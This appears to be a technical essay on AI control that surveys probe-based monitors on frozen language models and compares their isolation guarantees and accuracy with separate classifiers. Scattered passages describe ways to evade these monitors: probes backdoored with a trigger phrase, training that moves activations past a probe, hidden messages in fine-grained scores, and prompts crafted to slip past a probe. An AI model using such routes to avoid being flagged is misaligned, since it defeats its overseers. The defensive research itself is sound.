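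Matching hashes don't show that the head leaves the model's context unchanged. A language model keeps a cache of keys and values, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Anything the monitoring software leaves in this cache becomes part of x. One of the probes that Cunningham and colleagues tested needs extra text at the end of the prompt, asking the model whether the dialogue contains information that enables biological harm, perhaps hidden behind code words. The probe reads the activations at the last token of this question. If the software failed to remove the question from the cache, the model would answer the user with that question still in its context, and its answers would differ from the base model's even though its weights were the same.

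*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a head that avoids this. To speed up generation, many recent models include a small extra layer that drafts the next few tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. Zhang and colleagues freeze both the model and the drafting layer. They append up to five trained vectors after the text, run the drafting layer on them and turn the result into a score with one more trained vector. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they train only about 18,000 parameters. The appended vectors' keys and values go into a scratch buffer that the software discards after reading the score, so later tokens cannot attend to them. The head reads only tokens that the main model has already accepted.

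Zhang and colleagues present this isolation as a property of the design. A developer can test an implementation by comparing the cache before and after the head runs. A leak into the drafting layer's cache would probably do limited harm, because the main model checks every draft. If the checking procedure is correct, worse drafts slow generation but don't change the probabilities of the final text.

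The score must also not influence which text the system keeps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on Google's Gemini models whose score can trigger a countermeasure in place of further generation. The model's probabilities are unchanged, but users receive something different whenever the countermeasure runs. The share of responses replaced limits the size of this effect. If the system replaces 2% of responses, the average of any per-response metric that ranges from 0 to 1 can change by at most 0.02.

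Using the score to choose among responses is far riskier. Suppose the base model writes a working attack once in 1,000 attempts. If a system samples 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a head that recognises working attacks perfectly would raise the success rate from 0.1% to 63%. The frozen model hasn't changed, but combined with the head it would be much better at hacking than the model the examiners tested.

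Blocking another AI system's actions doesn't break the guarantee in this way. A blocked agent may try something else, and the monitor will then read a transcript it would otherwise never have seen. But the guarantee holds for every input, even those that arrive because of the monitor's earlier scores.

### Identical functions and identical bits

The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total of 1.0043 is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so it rounds up. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives a result that also rounds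 to 1.

On a busy server, the order of additions depends on other users' requests. The server processes several requests together as a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes (*LLM-42*, 2026). The same request can therefore produce different numbers, and sometimes different tokens, from one run to the next. This is the main reason most services give varying answers, according to an analysis quoted by Willison (2025). The analysis also found that a common alternative explanation, that processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, rarely applies because the operation that would cause this is rare when a language model runs.

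Yuan and colleagues measured the effect with four models that always chose their most likely token, which removed randomness from sampling. They ran each model under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 runs. For a model that answers without long reasoning, the standard deviation was 1.71 points. Longer responses give a small rounding difference more chances to flip a token, and every later token may then differ. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations were zero or a small fraction of a point.

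A developer who compares text from before and after adding a head may therefore find differences when nothing is wrong. The head can even cause some of them indirectly, because its extra computation changes how requests are batched. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, two runs of the same model produced identical text until one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The KL divergence at that token is about 0.002 nats, which is a hundred times the average per token that a limit of 0.02 nats allows over a 1,000-token response. However, the divergence is presumably larger at a token where two runs diverge than at a typical one.

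To verify the guarantee, the developer can fix the machine, the software and the batch, run the same prompts with the head switched on and off, and compare the probabilities bit by bit. This is a much better test than measuring KL divergence on a live server. If the probabilities differ, either the software has changed the order of some additions or one of the conditions has failed, and the developer should find out which. Rounding does little to weaken a conclusion about the model's abilities, because the base model had the same kind of noise when the examiners tested it and no training pushes the noise towards a dangerous skill.

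### Branches and adapters that can still write

The branches with retrained layers in Cunningham and colleagues' study are a borderline case, because they give their verdicts by predicting words, as any language model does. The main model's text is unchanged as long as the branch keeps its own cache. But the branch could also write text, which nobody has examined. Cunningham and colleagues retrained up to half of the model's layers, which leaves a lot of room for new behaviour.

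Such a branch counts as an output-only head only if the system reads nothing from it except the probability of "harmful". Documenting this restriction does little to stop someone from sampling from the branch later. The developer can enforce it by cutting the branch's output matrix down to the two rows for the verdict words, so the branch cannot produce any other words.

Removing a model's ability to write doesn't keep its trunk frozen, though. For comparison with their probes, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, turned several language models into classifiers by replacing the output matrix with a linear head and then training the whole model. These classifiers can't write text, but their trunks have changed, and anyone with the weights and the original output matrix could recombine them into a language model that no examiner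 has seen. Removing the matrix is enough if the developer is concerned only with what the deployed system can say, but relying on earlier tests of the weights requires an unchanged trunk.

A LoRA adapter that the software can switch off is another compromise. Switching it off restores the base model exactly, provided that the developer keeps the adapter and base weights in separate files and never merges and rounds them. Text generated with the adapter on needs the same tests as text from any other adapted monitor. The guarantee therefore depends on the switch and on who or what controls it.

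The guarantee also depends on the cache. An ordinary adapter changes the keys and values of every token it reads, so a cache made with the adapter on differs from the base model's. *Activated LoRA* (2025) proposes an adapter that acts only on tokens after a special sequence that activates it. A monitor built this way would read the transcript with the base model's weights and use the adapted weights only for the verdict. The base model and the adapter can then share one cache for the transcript, which saves computation. For 100,000 tokens of transcript and 20 new ones, the adapter's first token takes on the order of 100,000 × 20, or 2 million, attention operations. An ordinary adapter would have to process the transcript again, which takes on the order of 100,020², or about 10 billion.

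The tokens an adapter generates after the call have adapted keys and values, which the base model must not reuse. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, prevents this. vLLM labels each block of the cache using the tokens in the block and before it, and reuses a block when the labels match. For an ordinary adapter, the label also includes the adapter's identity, so the base model never reuses its blocks. For an activated adapter, vLLM leaves the identity out for tokens before the call and includes it for tokens generated after the call. A bug that left it out everywhere could feed the adapter's keys and values to the base model and change the text it generates, even though every weight would still have the right hash.

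### When the trunk changes later

Developers replace and retrain models, and the guarantee ends the first time they update the trunk. After that, the trunk's text output needs the same tests and limits as any adapted monitor's. The old head may also stop working, because it was trained on activations that the trunk no longer produces.

The clearest failure comes from training a model against its own probes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against fixed probes moved the models' activations across the probes' decision boundary but left the harmful behaviour in place.

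A model with only two activations shows how this can happen. Suppose harmful answers initially produce (2, 2), harmless ones produce (−2, −2), and the probe flags any answer whose first number is above zero. If training then moves the harmful answers to (−2, 2), the probe flags nothing. The second number still separates the two kinds of answer, so a new probe could use it to classify them perfectly.

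Something similar seems true of real models. The researchers updated the probes throughout training, then fitted new linear probes to the finished models. For harmfulness, the new probes had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The finished models still contained the information, but a developer would have needed new labels and a new probe to extract it.

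Training unrelated to the probe may do much less damage. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models that other developers had made from the same base. One was trained on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model, and the other was the ordinary chat version.

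His main test set, XSTest, uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on this set, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts that the probes had never seen. These changes are small, but Tsatsos says he has not shown equivalence. For the reasoning models, his 95% intervals on XSTest include losses of up to 0.045, and he considers those intervals too narrow.

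The activations had changed considerably in the meantime. Tsatsos measured the direction from each model's average activations for safe prompts to its average for unsafe ones, and found that it had rotated by 17° to 35°. If only rotation mattered, a probe would keep a share of the class separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 87% for 30°. The probes kept 88% to 98% on the reasoning models, in each case more than the angle predicts. A linear probe measures activations along only one direction, so movement at right angles to it has no effect, and some of the rotation may have been of this kind. The size of the angle did not predict how well a probe would transfer.

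A monitor's behavior can change even when its AUC is stable, because AUC measures only the order of the scores. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the reasoning models. A developer who updates the trunk should therefore test the head again and choose a new threshold, even if the head still ranks prompts well.

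One of the two papers trained models to lower the probes' scores, while the developers of the models Tsatsos studied didn't know about his probes. Training a monitor's trunk on verdicts falls between these cases, because it doesn't reward evading an existing probe but acts on the same information that the probe reads.

### What a head can still get wrong

The guarantee does not cover whether the verdicts are correct, since a head that gives every transcript a score of zero meets all the conditions above. Probes also make some strange mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs to recognise high-stakes interactions, in which the text suggests that significant harm could follow. One of their probes gave a high score to a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and a low score when they removed the word "emergency". It could also miss prompts in favour of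 "responsible money laundering".

Tsatsos checked how far his probes depended on wording by comparing them with a classifier that only counts short character sequences in the prompt. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's. On the second test set, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, so for one of the four models the probe was hardly better than the text classifier.

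An attacker could also plant a backdoor in the head. Like a rank-one change to the weights, a linear probe can react to a single phrase, giving a low score to any transcript that contains it. The attacker could train the probe to do this by adding harmful examples that contain the phrase to the training data and labelling them harmless. The model's text would stay exactly the same, but a monitored AI that knew the phrase could use it to keep harmful actions from being flagged.

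The argument doesn't limit the size of g, so the head could be another language model with billions of parameters that takes activations as input. It could learn things that the trunk doesn't know, and examining the trunk wouldn't reveal them. As long as it outputs only a score, it can't write an attack or run a command, and the damage it can do is mostly limited to misleading scores. A fine-grained score also leaves some room for hidden messages. At 16 bits each, the scores for 200,000 transcripts a day add up to 400 kilobytes, compared with 25 kilobytes for yes-or-no verdicts. A linear probe with a few thousand weights is much less of a concern, and the developer can at least examine the directions it uses.

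### The price in accuracy

Cunningham and colleagues compare heads with separate classifiers most directly. They trained all of them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included 2,500 that human attackers had used successfully against other safeguards. Developers can tolerate few false alarms, so the researchers scored each classifier on how many harmful prompts it caught while flagging between 0.1% and 10% of harmless ones.

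| Classifier | Extra computation, % of the guarded model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1 | Below a separate classifier that costs 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1 | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3 | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | About equal to a separate classifier that costs 25% |

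The compute figures for the probe with a moving average, the averaging probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because the true figures depend on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential.

These figures somewhat overstate how well a head would work for a developer with a small trusted monitor, because the heads tested read the activations of the large model being monitored. If a small trunk gives two transcripts the same activations, every head on it gives them the same score.

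For such a developer, it is more useful to compare a head with full training of the same model. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, the classifier with one retrained layer performed nearly as well as a version of the large model with every layer trained. That is encouraging, but the retrained layer is a borderline case among these heads, and the linear probe, the strictest kind, did noticeably worse.

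Cunningham and colleagues also warn that probes may be less robust under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. A small, separate monitor that reads the transcript is less exposed, but an attacker who controls what the transcript contains can still influence the monitor's activations.

McKenzie and colleagues found a similar gap when false alarms had to be rare. Their probes read Llama-3.3-70B and on average ranked interactions about as well as fine-tuned classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes interactions, while the best language model caught 55%. If 200 of the 200,000 transcripts a monitor reads each day were high-stakes, both would raise about 2,000 false alarms, and the probe would catch 86 high-stakes transcripts while the language model would catch 110.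 The probe takes roughly a millionth of the computation, assuming the trunk is already running for some other purpose. A dedicated monitor has to run the trunk just for the probe, so most of that saving disappears.

Better designs can close much of the gap. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and selected the best of 100 training runs for each design. The table compares three of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, given a written instruction to classify the prompts. All figures are in per cent. The long prompts contain up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless computer code.

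| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.63 |
| Selected probe | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an instruction | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe that averages all tokens misses nearly every long attack. A moving average catches nearly all of them but flags more than an eighth of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, passes each token's activations through a small network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Another probe did slightly better after training on long prompts,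 but training it took 22 times as much compute.

Zhang and colleagues also got better results by letting the head use many positions at once. The task was to find personal details hidden in documents of about 2,000 tokens. A small network given a single vector per document was right 72% of the time, while their head, which can use the whole text, was right on all 100 test documents.

A developer who wants to keep the trunk frozen can also prompt the base model, as in the last row of the Gemini table. A written instruction changes no weights, so a prompted base model has exactly the same guarantee as one with a head. In both the Gemini study and McKenzie and colleagues' study, asking a large model for a verdict worked at least as well on average as the best probes trained without examples from real use, although the margins of error in the Gemini study are wide. A head is worth training mainly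 because it takes less compute to run, or because the developer has labelled examples that an instruction can't convey. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe improved considerably with as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used, and that with more it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

A developer can also combine a probe with a stronger model. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone. The guarantee holds for both stages if the stronger model is also a base model with an instruction and no further training, but only for the first stage if it is a fine-tuned classifier. An attacker may look for prompts that the probe confidently passes, since those never reach the stronger model.

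Finally, a head doesn't reason through the transcript in words before giving its verdict, whereas Martin and Roger's strongest monitor did. The frozen model can write out the reasoning instead, and the head can read the activations at the end. This preserves the guarantee, because the base model would have written the same reasoning anyway. However, the monitor then has to generate perhaps thousands of tokens for every transcript, and training on verdicts won't improve the reasoning.
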